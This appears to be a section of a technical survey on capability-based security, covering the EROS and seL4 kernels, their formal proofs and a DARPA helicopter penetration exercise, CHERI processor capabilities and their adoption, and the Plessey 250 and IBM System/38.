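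Much of the speed came from translating capabilities into forms that the processor could use directly. On disk, a capability contains an object's identifier and a version number, which lets the kernel reject old capabilities after reusing the object's storage. An address space is a tree of capabilities that ends in pages. When a program runs, the kernel converts the relevant parts of the tree into ordinary page tables, so the processor can check memory accesses without consulting the capabilities again. The kernel also keeps active processes in a processor-specific table and handles the most common messages through a short code path.

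The slides also compare EROS with L4, a microkernel known for very fast inter-process communication (IPC). A message took 640 cycles on EROS and 454 on L4. Shapiro and colleagues say the designs differ for security reasons. For example, EROS saves all the registers, where L4 saves most of them, because a leftover value could serve as a covert channel. EROS messages can also carry capabilities and have a fixed maximum size. A 40% slowdown on each message is noticeable, but it is far smaller than the gap between CAL-TSS's performance and what its users needed.

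Larry McVoy, who created the lmbench suite of system benchmarks, complains in *Benchmarks* (2022) that the EROS team copied tests from lmbench and broke the suite's rules by publishing only some of the results. The complaint matters because seven selected operations cannot show how a whole system performs, but it doesn't suggest that the seven measurements were wrong. They show that a capability kernel on ordinary hardware can match Linux at basic operations, which was the point in dispute.

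### Applications and successors

In June 1999, Shapiro told a mailing list that EROS was quite fast but had "minimal applications" and still needed an internet protocol stack. In the same discussion, tytso (1999) argued in *Some very thought-provoking ideas about OS architecture* that capabilities ruled out compatibility with POSIX, the standard Unix interface, because calls such as `open` would need an extra argument for the capability and developers would have to change their programs. KeyNIX had avoided this problem, but only by giving up most of the protection between Unix programs.

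Opinions differ on how much we can learn from the existing applications. According to an undated talk abstract from CERIAS, Purdue University's computer security center, EROS was arguably the first fast capability system with enough application code for a retrospective evaluation. Twenty years after the EROS paper, Shapiro wrote in Schnabel's thread that the whole family had too few applications for a sensible comparison with Unix or Windows. Both can be right if the EROS team had written enough code to find faults in the design, but not enough to compare it overall with other systems.

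Programs in high-level languages need to pass many capabilities between procedures, and KeyKOS's 16 capability slots made this slow and awkward. Shapiro thinks the early developers missed the problem because they were comfortable writing assembly code.

Another fault was that a sender always had to wait until the recipient was ready. For example, a terminal might have one domain handling input and another handling output. When the user presses Ctrl-S to pause the output, the input domain has to tell the output domain to stop. If the output domain is busy, the input domain stops instead. EROS could avoid this only with extra helper domains, which took up memory and slowed the system down.

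Shapiro's next system, Coyotos, addressed both faults. It let programs keep capabilities in special pages of their address space, and added notifications that don't make the sender wait. It also let several processors work in the kernel at once. Shapiro says that KeyKOS's approach in effect required a single lock around the whole kernel, which would have severely limited its speed, although Bomberger and colleagues had called the move to multiprocessors straightforward. Coyotos did not attract a body of applications either. When Shapiro recommended it to a hobbyist in 2020, he suggested starting by reviving the tool that generated its documentation.

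CapROS, led by the former KeyKOS developer Charles Landau, continued EROS more directly and kept its persistence. In 2020 Landau wrote that it could run on real hardware, "but none that is currently available". In *CapROS status* (2022), Landau welcomed newer capability systems such as Fuchsia and seL4 but considered them partial solutions compared with KeyKOS and its descendants, though he said he might be missing information.

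## Formal proofs and attack exercises on the seL4 kernel

EROS attracted few applications, but work on it led to a mathematical proof that a capability system can confine a program. Miller and colleagues list the belief that capability systems cannot do this among their capability myths. The proof covered only the design of EROS, but researchers in Sydney later extended such proofs to the code of another capability kernel, seL4. Professional attackers then tested a helicopter that ran seL4.

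### The EROS confinement proof

EROS creates programs with a "constructor", its version of the KeyKOS factory. *The EROS Constructor* (Shapiro, 2005) calls it the basic mechanism for constructing processes, so checking for confinement is a normal part of starting a program. *Thinking About Capabilities* (Shapiro, 2004) explains that the constructor examines the capabilities a new program will start with. If they are all safe, the program can write only to the client that requested it, and any further permission must come from that client. A capability for another constructor counts as safe if the programs it builds are also confined.

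Shapiro and Samuel Weber published the proof in *Verifying the EROS Confinement Mechanism* (2000). They modelled the system as processes, objects and capabilities, with rules for what each operation can change. They worked out everything a program could ever alter given its initial capabilities, then proved that no sequence of permitted operations could alter anything else. The theorem is that a program whose initial capabilities pass the constructor's check can write to the outside only through capabilities its client supplies. The constructor therefore needs to check those initial capabilities only once, at the start, and nobody has to inspect the program's code.

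The theorem is about the model, so a missing check in the real kernel could break confinement without contradicting the theorem. Shapiro wrote in his 2004 slides that the confinement mechanism is verified but the implementation "is not (and won't be)".

Earlier projects had tried to verify the code itself. The team behind UCLA Secure Unix, a capability kernel of the 1970s, spent four to five person-years on the project and finished about 90% of the specifications but only 20% of the code proofs. The system was up to ten times slower than standard Unix, which the team blamed on its compiler and on slow switching between processes. PSOS, a design from the same period based on tagged capabilities, got only a few illustrative proofs. William Bevier verified a complete kernel, KIT, in the late 1980s, but it had about 300 machine instructions and could not create new processes.

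### Capability spaces and untyped memory

seL4 comes from NICTA, an Australian research center, and belongs to the L4 family of fast microkernels. Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone, in *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel*, name CAP, KeyKOS and EROS as inspirations for its protection system. The kernel provides threads, address spaces and IPC, and leaves most other services to ordinary programs.

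Every system call invokes a capability. The kernel keeps capabilities in tables called CNodes, which can refer to other CNodes, and all the tables a thread can reach in this way make up its capability space. Suppose a thread tries to send a message using the hexadecimal number FA10. The kernel looks up position FA in the thread's first table and finds a second table. At position 10 of that table, it finds a capability for an endpoint, an object through which threads exchange messages. If the capability permits sending, the kernel delivers the message.

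seL4 manages memory in a more unusual way. At startup the kernel reserves a fixed amount for itself and gives the first program capabilities for the rest, which is called untyped memory. A program that needs a new thread, page table or endpoint must provide a block of untyped memory for the kernel to "retype". The kernel does this only if the new objects fit inside the block without overlapping and no existing objects have been made from it. Otherwise a program could turn the memory holding a page table into an ordinary page, rewrite it, and give itself access to any memory in the machine.

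The kernel never allocates memory on its own, so a program can use only the memory it holds capabilities for and cannot exhaust the kernel's memory by making many requests. The scheme also helps with revocation, because the kernel records which capabilities derive from each untyped block. A supervisor needs only one operation, and none of the forwarding objects that Redell proposed, to take back everything a subsystem built from a block.

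### Message speed in 2026

seL4's *Performance* page gives results from 17 November 2026 for a client calling a server in another address space and for the server's reply. The last column converts the call into nanoseconds.

| Processor | Clock | Call | Reply | Time for call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A9, 32-bit | 1.0 GHz | 372 cycles | 354 cycles | 372 ns |
| Arm A57 | 1.9 GHz | 419 cycles | 431 cycles | 221 ns |
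| Intel Haswell | 3.4 GHz | 790 cycles | 653 cycles | 232 ns |
| Intel Skylake, without Meltdown mitigation | 3.4 GHz | 741 cycles | 597 cycles | 218 ns |
| RISC-V U54 | 1.5 GHz | 744 cycles | 751 cycles | 496 ns |

EROS needed 640 cycles for a message in 1999, or 1.6 microseconds on its 400 MHz processor. The number of cycles has changed less than the time, because processors now run much faster. On the same Haswell model, Trustworthy Systems' *Microkernel Performance Metrics* gives 301 cycles for a one-way message in 2013. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2013 test used 32-bit mode and came before the discovery of Meltdown, a processor flaw that forced kernels to do more work when switching to and from user programs.

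The developers call seL4 the fastest kernel for IPC, but acknowledge that independent comparisons are scarce. They also compare the overhead to that of normal function calls in a monolithic system, which seems too generous, since an ordinary function call usually takes a few cycles. The timings still show that a verified capability kernel can be fast. The original aim was to perform within 10% of the fastest kernels of the time, and Klein, Derrin and colleagues (2009) reported performance comparable to other fast L4 kernels.

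### From the specification to the machine code

The 2009 paper announced a proof that seL4's C code follows its specification. The specification describes what each system call should do, and the proof shows that the code can never do anything the specification doesn't allow. The researchers wrote the proof by hand in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step.

According to slides from NICTA (2010), the proof means that the verified code has no buffer overflows, null pointer errors, memory leaks or infinite loops, and that an attacker cannot inject code into it. The slides also note that the proof does not imply that the kernel is "secure" in some undefined sense or that it has no covert channels. The code may still do something unintended if the specification allows it.

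The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covered 7,500 lines of the C but not the assembly or the code that starts the machine. The proof script was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each verified line of C. Designing, documenting, implementing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, including the time spent developing new tools.

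A kernel can follow its specification and still fail to isolate programs if the specification is badly designed. Elkaduwe and colleagues had already studied this problem with a simplified model of seL4, based on the take-grant model of 1977. The model is a graph whose arrows represent capabilities, with labels showing whether the holder may read, write, pass on capabilities or create objects.

In one example, the first program creates two subsystems. It gives each one some untyped memory, a capability to send data to the other, and the right to pass on capabilities within itself. The first program must then delete its own capabilities for both and exit, because all three count as a single subsystem in the model as long as it can pass capabilities to both. After that, no sequence of system calls can give one subsystem authority over the other's memory. The two can still exchange data, so this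 guarantee is weaker than full confinement.

Proving such properties for a model is far easier than verifying code, and the model proof seems to have taken only a few weeks. Like the EROS proof, however, it does not directly establish anything about the running kernel. The developers still label the take-grant model in seL4's proof repository as not connected to the code.

In *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues proved two properties of the kernel's specification. Integrity limits what the kernel may change on a program's behalf, and authority confinement limits how capabilities can spread. Both properties also apply to the C code, because a 2009 proof had shown that the code implements the specification. They hold only if the system starts with a suitable distribution of capabilities. If a designer gives a camera driver a capability for the flight controls, the kernel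 will correctly let the driver use it.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe further extensions in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. One covers the short code path that handles the most common messages. Another proves confidentiality, meaning that a program cannot learn about another part of the system through the kernel unless the policy allows it. The confidentiality proof excludes timing channels, which Elkaduwe and colleagues thought impossible to eliminate on standard hardware. A program could therefore still signal to a cooperating program in some of the ways that Lampson described in 1973.

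The 2009 proof also assumed that the compiler translates C correctly, but compilers have bugs. The seL4 proofs page cites researchers who tested compilers with randomly generated programs and found errors in the central stages of every one except CompCert, which has its own correctness proof. Klein, Andronick and colleagues removed the assumption about the compiler by proving that the kernel's machine code matches the C. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's lead researchers, reported in the microkerneldude blog post *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* that RISC-V was the first 64-bit architecture with such a proof.

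The proofs still assume that the hardware behaves as the model describes. They also take parts of the kernel for granted, and the developers rely on testing for those parts. Each proof applies only to particular processors and settings, so using an untested option or changing the code can mean the proof doesn't cover a product. Even with these extensions, the seL4 team writes that it is "still just at the beginning of verifying entire systems".

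### The helicopter exercise

The US defense research agency DARPA tested seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program, which ran from 2012 to 2017. One test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018), by several of seL4's developers, reports that in 2013 a team of professional penetration testers broke into the original system and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked.

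Engineers then rebuilt the software on the mission computer, which communicates with the flight computer. They installed seL4 as the kernel and moved existing Linux software into separate virtual machines, including one for the camera. The attackers received full administrator access to the camera's Linux system, as if they had already broken into it. They could disrupt that system but could not break out into the rest of the computer. In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while malicious camera software and an infected USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight.

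This result is stronger evidence than an absence of reported attacks, because skilled people tried to break the system and started with an advantage. The setting was also realistic, with large amounts of unverified Linux code still running. But the rebuild changed several things at once. The original design had little internal separation, and another kernel with well-chosen partitions might also have stopped the attackers. The exercise therefore doesn't show how much of the protection came from capabilities or the proofs, and how much came from dividing up the software. The team may also have missed an attack in the limited test. And seL4 would have delivered any message that the camera was allowed to send, even one that the flight software mishandled.

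### Products that use seL4 and its relatives

Little Bird was a demonstration aircraft, and clear evidence of seL4 in mass-produced equipment is harder to find. The best example is the Chinese carmaker NIO, which uses seL4 in SkyOS, the operating system for its newer electric vehicles. This suggests that a commercial engineering team found the kernel practical, but it doesn't mean that the cars as a whole are verified. The kernel's proofs don't cover drivers, applications, or configurations in which one seL4 kernel runs on several processor cores.

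Phones have used unverified relatives of seL4 in much greater numbers. OKL4, a commercial kernel from Open Kernel Labs, ran on the modem chips of many phones. Trustworthy Systems called it "quite similar to seL4" on an old project page and told readers that their smartphone might be running it. The page is not reliable evidence about current phones, since General Dynamics bought Open Kernel Labs in 2012. According to Apple's security guide, the Secure Enclave, the processor that protects keys and passcodes on Apple devices, runs a customized version of L4.

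These products show that small kernels of this family can work reliably on a very large scale. They are poor evidence for seL4's proofs, which don't apply to different code. Huawei's HongMeng kernel is also separate code. Apple's guide doesn't establish that capabilities control access inside the Secure Enclave.

### The falling cost of proof

The seL4 team spent 25 person-years on a verified kernel of under 10,000 lines, an effort few companies could afford to repeat. Better tools have since reduced the work. *Atmosphere* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a project to build a verified kernel in Rust, whose strict memory rules make programs easier to reason about. The project uses Verus, a tool that passes many proof steps to an automatic solver.

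AI systems can now write proofs as well. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex steps alone but still needed an expert to manage the project. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make verification much cheaper and more common. He points out that a model's tendency to invent things does little harm here, because a small proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model can try again.

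Even if proofs took less work, people would still have to make the hardest judgments. People wrote seL4's specification and decided what isolation should mean, and those who build systems on seL4 must decide which program should hold which capability. A proof checker cannot determine whether these decisions are right.

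## Experiments on CHERI processors and the state of their adoption

In the helicopter exercise, seL4 confined the attackers to the camera's Linux system but could do nothing about the bugs inside it. CHERI applies capabilities at a much smaller scale, with one for every pointer in a C or C++ program. Two industrial processor designs have used it. Morello is Arm's prototype, based on a processor common in cloud computing, and CHERIoT is a microcontroller design that began at Microsoft. *CHERI* (Watson, Chisnall and colleagues, 2024) explains that earlier capability systems often required people to adopt new languages or rewrite their software. CHERI's designers wanted existing C programs to work after recompiling, with few changes.

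### Inside a CHERI capability

On a 64-bit processor, a CHERI capability occupies 128 bits, twice the size of an ordinary pointer, plus a hidden tag bit. Half of the 128 bits hold the address, and the rest hold the bounds, the permissions and a type. The draft standard from RISC-V International, which maintains an open instruction set, describes how each part works.

The bounds are two addresses, a base and a top, and a program may access address A only if base ≤ A < top. CHERI's first version stored both in full, so each capability took 256 bits. Later versions compress them roughly as floating-point numbers do, so the bounds are exact for small objects and rounded for large ones. CHERIoT fits a whole capability into 64 bits, with only nine bits of precision for the bounds. By a rough calculation, it would round an object of 4,097 bytes up to 4,112, whereas guarded pointers would have needed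 8,192.

The permissions include reading, writing, executing, and loading or storing other capabilities. A program can remove permissions from a capability but never add any. A capability that lacks one particular permission works much like KeyKOS's sense key. Any unsealed capability loaded through it loses the right to write, so a program can share a whole linked list as read-only without copying it.

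A type other than zero means the capability is sealed. A program cannot change a sealed capability or use it to access memory until something with the right authority unseals it. A "sentry", or sealed entry, is a sealed capability that the processor unseals when a program jumps to it. Code that holds a sentry for a function can therefore call the function from its beginning but cannot jump into the middle.

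Each capability has a tag that shows whether the capability is genuine. Memory has one tag for every 16 bytes, which adds about 0.8% to the storage required. Software cannot set a tag directly, and writing ordinary data over any of the 16 bytes clears it. When the machine starts, the processor provides capabilities that cover all of memory, and every later capability must be derived from one of these.

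### A buffer overflow

Suppose a function reserves 32 bytes for a user name, at addresses 4,000 to 4,031. The return address comes directly after them and tells the processor where to continue when the function ends. The function calls a copying routine that doesn't check the length of the name, and an attacker sends 40 bytes. On an ordinary 64-bit processor, the last eight bytes replace the return address, so the attacker chooses which code runs next.

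On a CHERI processor, the attack proceeds differently:

1. The function creates a capability with base 4,000 and top 4,032, and passes it to the copying routine. FreeBSD Foundation's *Debugging with CHERI* notes that without this step the routine could access the thread's entire stack.
2. The routine writes the first 32 bytes, and each write passes the bounds check.
3. The routine moves its pointer to 4,032. The processor allows this, because C programs often hold a pointer just past the end of an array.
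4. The routine tries to write the 33rd byte. Since 4,032 is not below the top, the processor raises an exception before anything changes, and the operating system normally stops the program.

If some other bug let the attacker write over the saved return address, the write would clear its tag and the processor would not jump there. The attacker could still crash the program, which may be serious for a server. An overflow can also go undetected if it stays inside a single object, for example when an array is one field of a larger structure. A compiler could set tighter bounds on the array, but this would break some C programs that use a pointer to a field to reach the structure around it.

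### Freed memory

Bounds do not help when a program frees an object but keeps a pointer to it. If the system gives the same memory to a new object, the old pointer can read or alter the new contents. Like guarded pointers, CHERI has no central table in which to cancel the old pointer.

To keep old pointers from reaching reused memory on CHERI systems, the memory allocator puts freed objects in quarantine. The system periodically scans the program's memory and clears the tag of every capability that refers to a quarantined object, and the allocator can then reuse the space. Until the scan, an old pointer may still work, but it can only reach the old object. Early versions stopped the whole program during the scan. Newer versions let the program run and intercept its attempts to load capabilities from pages that haven't been scanned, though they still stop it briefly to inspect the registers.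 Quarantined objects also take up memory that the program could otherwise use.

CHERIoT has so little memory that it can scan it often, and its hardware provides extra tags to help. A blog post by CHERIoT (2026) assesses the design against a list of the 25 most important software weaknesses. It rates the use of freed memory as usually unexploitable on CHERI systems in general and reliably blocked on CHERIoT.

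Other CHERI systems have important gaps in their protection against old pointers, both for the stack and in the kernel. Functions create and discard stack objects too quickly for quarantine to be practical, so an old pointer into the stack can remain valid. CheriBSD, the version of FreeBSD for CHERI, does not scan for old pointers in its kernel. *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says it isn't yet clear whether a practical method exists, partly because kernels allocate and free memory so often. Linux's network code, for example, allocates memory for every packet.

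### Calls between compartments

A photo viewer could put its image decoder in a separate compartment, so that a malicious picture cannot take over the rest of the program. In the model that RISC-V International describes, the two compartments share an address space, and calls between them go through a small piece of trusted code.

The viewer holds a sentry for this trusted code. The viewer passes one capability for the compressed picture and another for the memory where the decoded picture should go. The trusted code saves the viewer's other capabilities on a stack that neither compartment can access. A special register holds a sealed capability for this stack, which the trusted code can unseal but the compartments cannot. The trusted code then makes sure that none of the saved capabilities remain for the decoder to find, and jumps to the decoder. When the decoder finishes, the trusted code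 restores the viewer's capabilities.

Calls between compartments closely resemble the protected procedures of Dennis and Van Horn. The kernel schedules threads but does not handle these calls, because entering it each time would be too slow for a program with many compartments. The trusted code still has to save and restore capabilities, so CHERI reduces but does not eliminate the overhead of protecting the caller and callee from each other.

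There is much less evidence for compartments than for memory safety. Watson and colleagues list compartments under future work, and describe the shift from memory safety to compartments as moving from an "imperfect programmer" to a "malicious programmer". A system that protects against careless mistakes in an image decoder may still need considerable work before it can safely run a decoder written by an attacker.

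### Which past bugs CHERI would have stopped

In *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*, Joly, ElSherei and Amar (2020) considered every memory-safety vulnerability reported to Microsoft's Security Response Center in 2019 and judged that CHERI, combined with other defences, would have reliably stopped at least two thirds. According to Microsoft's later post *An armful of CHERIs* (2022), bounds and related checks would have stopped about 43% of these vulnerabilities, and protection for freed heap memory would have raised the figure to almost 70%.

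The reviewers also wrote working exploits against CheriBSD and a version of the WebKit browser engine, running in an emulator. They found that CHERI was very good at stopping accesses outside an object but needed more work to prevent misuse of freed memory and confusion between types. The WebKit exercise contributed to the CHERI team's decision to seal all pointers that determine which code runs next. In a separate DARPA-sponsored exercise, outside testers found two vulnerabilities in CHERI's trusted software.

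Watson, Laurie and Richardson (2021), in *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem*, reviewed past vulnerabilities in a Unix desktop, including the X11 display system, the Qt toolkit and KDE's applications. They assumed protection for freed memory and also considered compartments, which they had only sketched on a whiteboard. All three had worked on CHERI, so the study by Li and colleagues at the University of Utah is a useful check. Li's team examined 439 vulnerabilities in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels, with at least two people classifying each one.

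| Study | Vulnerabilities | Stopped without protection for freed memory | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Memory-safety reports from 2019 | 43% | Almost 70% |
| Watson and colleagues | X11 | | 91% |
| Watson and colleagues | Qt | | 82% |
| Watson and colleagues | KDE | | 43% |
| Watson and colleagues | Supporting libraries, mostly for images | | 100% |
| Li and colleagues | Linux and FreeBSD kernels | 35% | 61% |
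| Li and colleagues | Linux device drivers only | 38% | 70% |

The percentages have different denominators. Microsoft's review considered only memory-safety bugs, whereas the kernel study also included logical errors, leaks and deliberate panics, which CHERI was unlikely to stop. KDE's figure is probably low for a similar reason, since high-level applications tend to have more logical errors than image libraries do. For kernels, the column with the lower percentages is more realistic today, because CheriBSD's kernel doesn't yet protect freed memory.

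Li and colleagues estimate that rewriting the code in Rust would stop 84% of the same driver bugs. Rust prevents some errors that CHERI misses, such as freeing the same object twice, but a rewrite takes far more effort. CHERI also limits the damage from Rust's "unsafe" sections, where a mistake can otherwise expose all of memory.

These studies rely on informed judgments about old bugs, mostly made without running an attack. Their results also depend on whether a crash counts as stopping an attack. The Microsoft exploits and the DARPA exercise are more direct evidence, but neither shows how often a skilled attacker succeeds against a finished CHERI product.

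### Changing the software

For the desktop study, Watson, Laurie and Richardson adapted about six million lines of C and C++ in three staff months, though they were among the people best qualified to do the work. They changed 0.026% of the lines, or about 1,560. Most of the changes concerned older code that stored pointers in ordinary integers, which cannot hold a capability's bounds and tag. They ran the software only in emulators and tested its behaviour only to a limited extent, so they may have missed some problems.

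Lower-level software needed more changes. Watson and colleagues report a change rate of 1.4% for the FreeBSD kernel, over 50 times the desktop rate. Li and colleagues report that making the kernel use capabilities for all its pointers took seven months, while drivers often needed changes to only a couple of lines. Language runtimes are particularly difficult to adapt because they generate machine code and often store pointers in fewer bits. In 2024 CheriBSD had no memory-safe version of Java's standard runtime or of V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, and so no memory-safe Firefox or Chromium. It could still run unprotected versions.

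CheriBSD offered roughly 10,000 memory-safe packages in late 2023, compared with 24,000 ordinary ones for the same machine. Some, such as Qt, pass extensive tests and are used daily by the CHERI team, but others are known only to compile. CTSRD-CHERI's *Software ecosystem enablement* estimates that over 70 organizations have together adapted more than 100 million lines of code. This is good evidence that porting is feasible, but little evidence of how many people depend on the results, since most of that work ran on Morello, a research prototype. Linux is further behind, and CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Roadmap for Linux* says that adapting an operating system requires significant work.

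Companies testing CHERI also reported that porting unexpectedly exposed vulnerabilities they hadn't known about. Watson and colleagues think this is because CHERI is fast enough to test large programs that would run too slowly with the usual debugging tools.

### Speed and chip area

Morello let researchers measure CHERI on a processor built for real workloads. Arm made the four-core, 2.5 GHz chip by adding capabilities to its Neoverse N1, which increased the area of the cores and caches by less than 6%.

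The lowest measured slowdown was 5.7%, on a subset of SPECint 2006, a standard set of processor benchmarks. Arm had only a year to prototype Morello, and the finished chip handled some capability operations inefficiently, so the researchers took this measurement on an improved version of the design. They ran it on FPGAs, chips whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture, and adjusted how the compiled programs used capabilities. The 5.7% covers only bounds and related checks, not the scans for freed memory.

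The researchers estimate that a more mature design would slow the same programs by 1.8% to 3%. They obtained this range by running ordinary code with 128-bit pointers on the original Neoverse N1. Larger pointers take up more cache and memory bandwidth, so the test measures what is probably the main unavoidable source of slowdown. The estimate assumes that better engineering can hide nearly all the other overhead, which is plausible, but nobody had shown it on a chip.

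Even the higher figure is far below the factor of two to three that the 1988 study attributed to the iAPX 432's object model. CHERI needs no table lookups, and the processor can check the bounds while it calculates the address. Programs that use many pointers, such as language runtimes, may still slow down more than average.

The Morello results do not apply to CHERIoT. CHERIoT's first core, Ibex, is a small 32-bit core with a three-stage pipeline, so a given amount of checking circuitry takes up a larger share of it. The shorter capabilities and less precise bounds save space, and the chip can keep its tags alongside the data in its own memory. A microcontroller also has simpler defences, and often lacks the virtual memory that a larger processor uses to separate programs. A microcontroller buyer might therefore accept a larger percentage increase in area than a phone or server manufacturer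 would.

### From prototypes to products

The UK government has been CHERI's most consistent supporter. According to the government's *CHERI adoption and diffusion research*, its Digital Security by Design programme funded the hardware prototype and helped researchers and businesses develop software for it. The government later paid the CHERI Alliance, an industry group that promotes the technology, to study CHERI's adoption.

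The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) found that most organizations were still evaluating CHERI, building prototypes or running early pilots. Software had matured faster than hardware, and most users depended on FPGAs, development boards or prototype chips. The barriers included limited production silicon, an unfinished standard and weak commercial demand. These unfavourable findings are credible partly because the Alliance has an interest in presenting adoption favourably. Finney's interim slides for the same project, *CHERI Adoption Programme* (2026), put the supply of chips at the top of the list of obstacles and specifically mentioned chips that can run Linux.

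Microsoft has mostly done research on CHERI. Its *What's the smallest variety of CHERI?* (2022) describes a project by its research, security and chip teams to fit CHERI into a very small processor. That project became CHERIoT. The company also tested Morello. This work shows that a large potential customer is seriously interested in CHERI, but not that it uses CHERI in a product.

SCI Semiconductor, a British company co-founded by David Chisnall, one of CHERIoT's designers, is trying to sell the first chips. In 2024 Watson and colleagues, who include Chisnall, wrote that SCI expected to ship them from late that year. CHERIoT (2025), announcing version 1.0 in November, said that the first ICENI chips were on their way back from the factory and that mass production would follow in the new year. By then the design had two cores, Ibex and a faster one with a six-stage pipeline.

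SCI raised £5 million in September 2026, a year after a £2.5 million investment (Rahman, *Start-up behind ultra-secure microchip raises £5m*, 2026). *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (Tech.eu, 2026) reports more than £2 million in orders. *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M as Its Memory-Safe Chip Goes From Concept to* (Today's Startup News, 2026) lists partnerships with Microsoft and Google Research and £7.7 million in government contracts. These are small sums for a chip company, although SCI calls demand "overwhelming", and the government contracts are worth almost four times the reported orders. CHERI is close to passing the first test of success, shipping as a product, but it is too early to apply the second, which is whether it stays in use.

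### The unfinished RISC-V standard

RISC-V International is preparing a common standard for CHERI under the provisional name "Y". The standard would let compilers and operating systems support one version of CHERI instead of a different one for each chip.

RISC-V International's *RISC-V Tech Journal* records that the organization's architecture committee was still discussing the structure and naming of the extensions with the CHERI group in autumn 2025. The organization's *Notable changes in the RISC-V CHERI specification since v0.9.7.1* lists later changes, including new binary encodings for the instructions, which would prevent a chip built to the earlier draft from running programs compiled for the new one.

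In late May 2026 the RISC-V specification for CHERI was still a draft, numbered 0.9.8.2. Its status was "Stable", which means that RISC-V International expects few changes but anything could still change. *RISC-V Specs Under Development*, from the same organization, lists several steps after that, including a freeze, a 30-day public review and a vote by the board. LLVM's *[RISC-V][MC] Introduce initial support for RVY (CHERI)* (2026) shows that developers were already adding the draft's basic instructions to LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools.

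The lack of a final standard matters for CHERIoT because its first chips use its own instructions. CHERIoT's *ISA roadmap* (2024) describes a plan to base version 2.0 on the standard once it is ratified. Early customers can rely on version 1.0, which the project promises to support for years, but they may have to recompile their software for later chips.

### Why phones adopted memory tagging

Phone manufacturers have chosen a less demanding defence called memory tagging, which differs from CHERI's tagged memory. In Arm's version, each 16-byte block of memory has a four-bit label, and a pointer carries a matching label in otherwise unused address bits. When a program frees an object, the allocator changes the memory's label, so an old pointer no longer matches. The allocator can also give neighbouring objects different labels to catch overflows.

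Apple made memory tagging part of Memory Integrity Enforcement, which it introduced with the iPhone 17 in September 2025. Memory Integrity Enforcement combines tagging with allocators that separate data by type and with measures to stop attackers from discovering the tags. It protects the kernel and many operating system processes by default.

Memory tagging is easier to adopt than CHERI mainly because pointers stay the same size, so data structures keep their layout. Much of the work can go into the allocator instead of the programs that use it. Arm already offered the feature as part of its architecture, and Apple controls both the chip and the operating system. CHERI requires a larger change to the processor and recompilation of the software it protects. Watson and colleagues accept this difference and describe memory tagging as a minor change that manufacturers can introduce gradually.

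Memory tagging gives weaker protection than CHERI. Its four-bit labels have only 16 possible values, so a wrong pointer with a random label has a one in 16 chance of matching the memory it points to, and an attacker who learns a label can forge a pointer that carries it. Tagging also misses overflows that stay within the same 16-byte block. CHERI's checks do not depend on secrets or chance, and because programs cannot forge capabilities, it can also separate compartments inside one process. Memory tagging is still a reasonable choice for a phone manufacturer that mainly wants to make existing attacks harder, because it works with today's software.

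### Memory safety and wider authority

Most interest in CHERI concerns memory safety. SCI sells ICENI as a memory-safe chip, the Alliance introduces CHERI as a way to prevent memory corruption, and nearly all the experiments count memory bugs. This aim is narrower than Dennis and Van Horn's. Compiling `cp` for CheriBSD stops an attacker from taking control of it through a buffer overflow, but `cp` still opens files by name and runs with the user's ambient authority. A malicious version could delete the user's documents without breaking any of CHERI's rules.

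Preventing that requires changing the interfaces that programs use as well as the processor. The CHERIoT blog post gives the example of path traversal, in which an attacker supplies a file name that leads outside the intended directory. CHERIoT avoids this weakness only because it doesn't yet have a file system. Capsicum already solves the problem on FreeBSD with ordinary processors, as the post notes, and the CHERIoT project expects its future file system to use a similar interface.

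## Commercial histories of the Plessey 250 and IBM's System/38 and AS/400

Plessey and IBM were selling computers with capability hardware by 1980, decades before CHERI's first commercial chips, which are only now coming to market. Plessey's machine ran telephone and military networks but left no lasting product line. IBM's line still runs business systems. Pointers on IBM's machines still have hidden tags, but in ordinary programs they no longer contain access rights.

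### The Plessey 250

Plessey, a British electronics company, sold the System 250 from about 1972 for telephone switching and similar jobs in which a computer had to keep running after a fault. The processor had eight registers for data and eight for capabilities. Any instruction that used memory had to specify a capability register. The hardware then checked that the address fell inside that capability's segment and that the capability allowed the operation. No superuser could skip these checks, so the machine could catch a wrong address before it damaged another program's data.

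The British Army used the Plessey 250 in Ptarmigan, a mobile communications network that served in the 1991 Gulf War. The computer stayed in use for many years and relied on capabilities throughout, but claims that it ran for decades without trouble come mainly from advocates of the design. It did a specialized job, probably with software from few suppliers, so its history is better evidence of how well capabilities contain faults than of how well they stop attackers.

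The reasons the Plessey 250 line ended are poorly documented. Britain's telephone network moved to System X, a family of digital exchanges that Plessey developed with other companies, and GEC and Siemens bought Plessey in 1989. Both events probably made it hard to continue a line of specialized computers, whatever the merits of their capability design.

### One address space for memory and disk

IBM announced the System/38 in 1978 and delivered it in 1980. The machine grew out of Future System, an earlier IBM project, and at first supported only COBOL and RPG III, both languages for business software. *The IBM System/38* (Dahlby, Henry and colleagues, 1978) lists IBM's main objectives as making programs independent of the hardware, providing strong protection with little overhead, and building in support for common jobs such as running a database. Customers could therefore have many reasons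 to buy a System/38 without caring about capabilities.

The System/38's most unusual feature was its single-level store, which puts memory and disk in one address space. Suppose a payroll program needs an employee's record. On most computers, the program has the operating system copy data from a file into memory. On the System/38, it uses a pointer to the payroll data as if the data were already in memory, and the machine fetches pages from disk as needed. Levy's chapter *The IBM System/38* explains that the machine didn't need a traditional file system.

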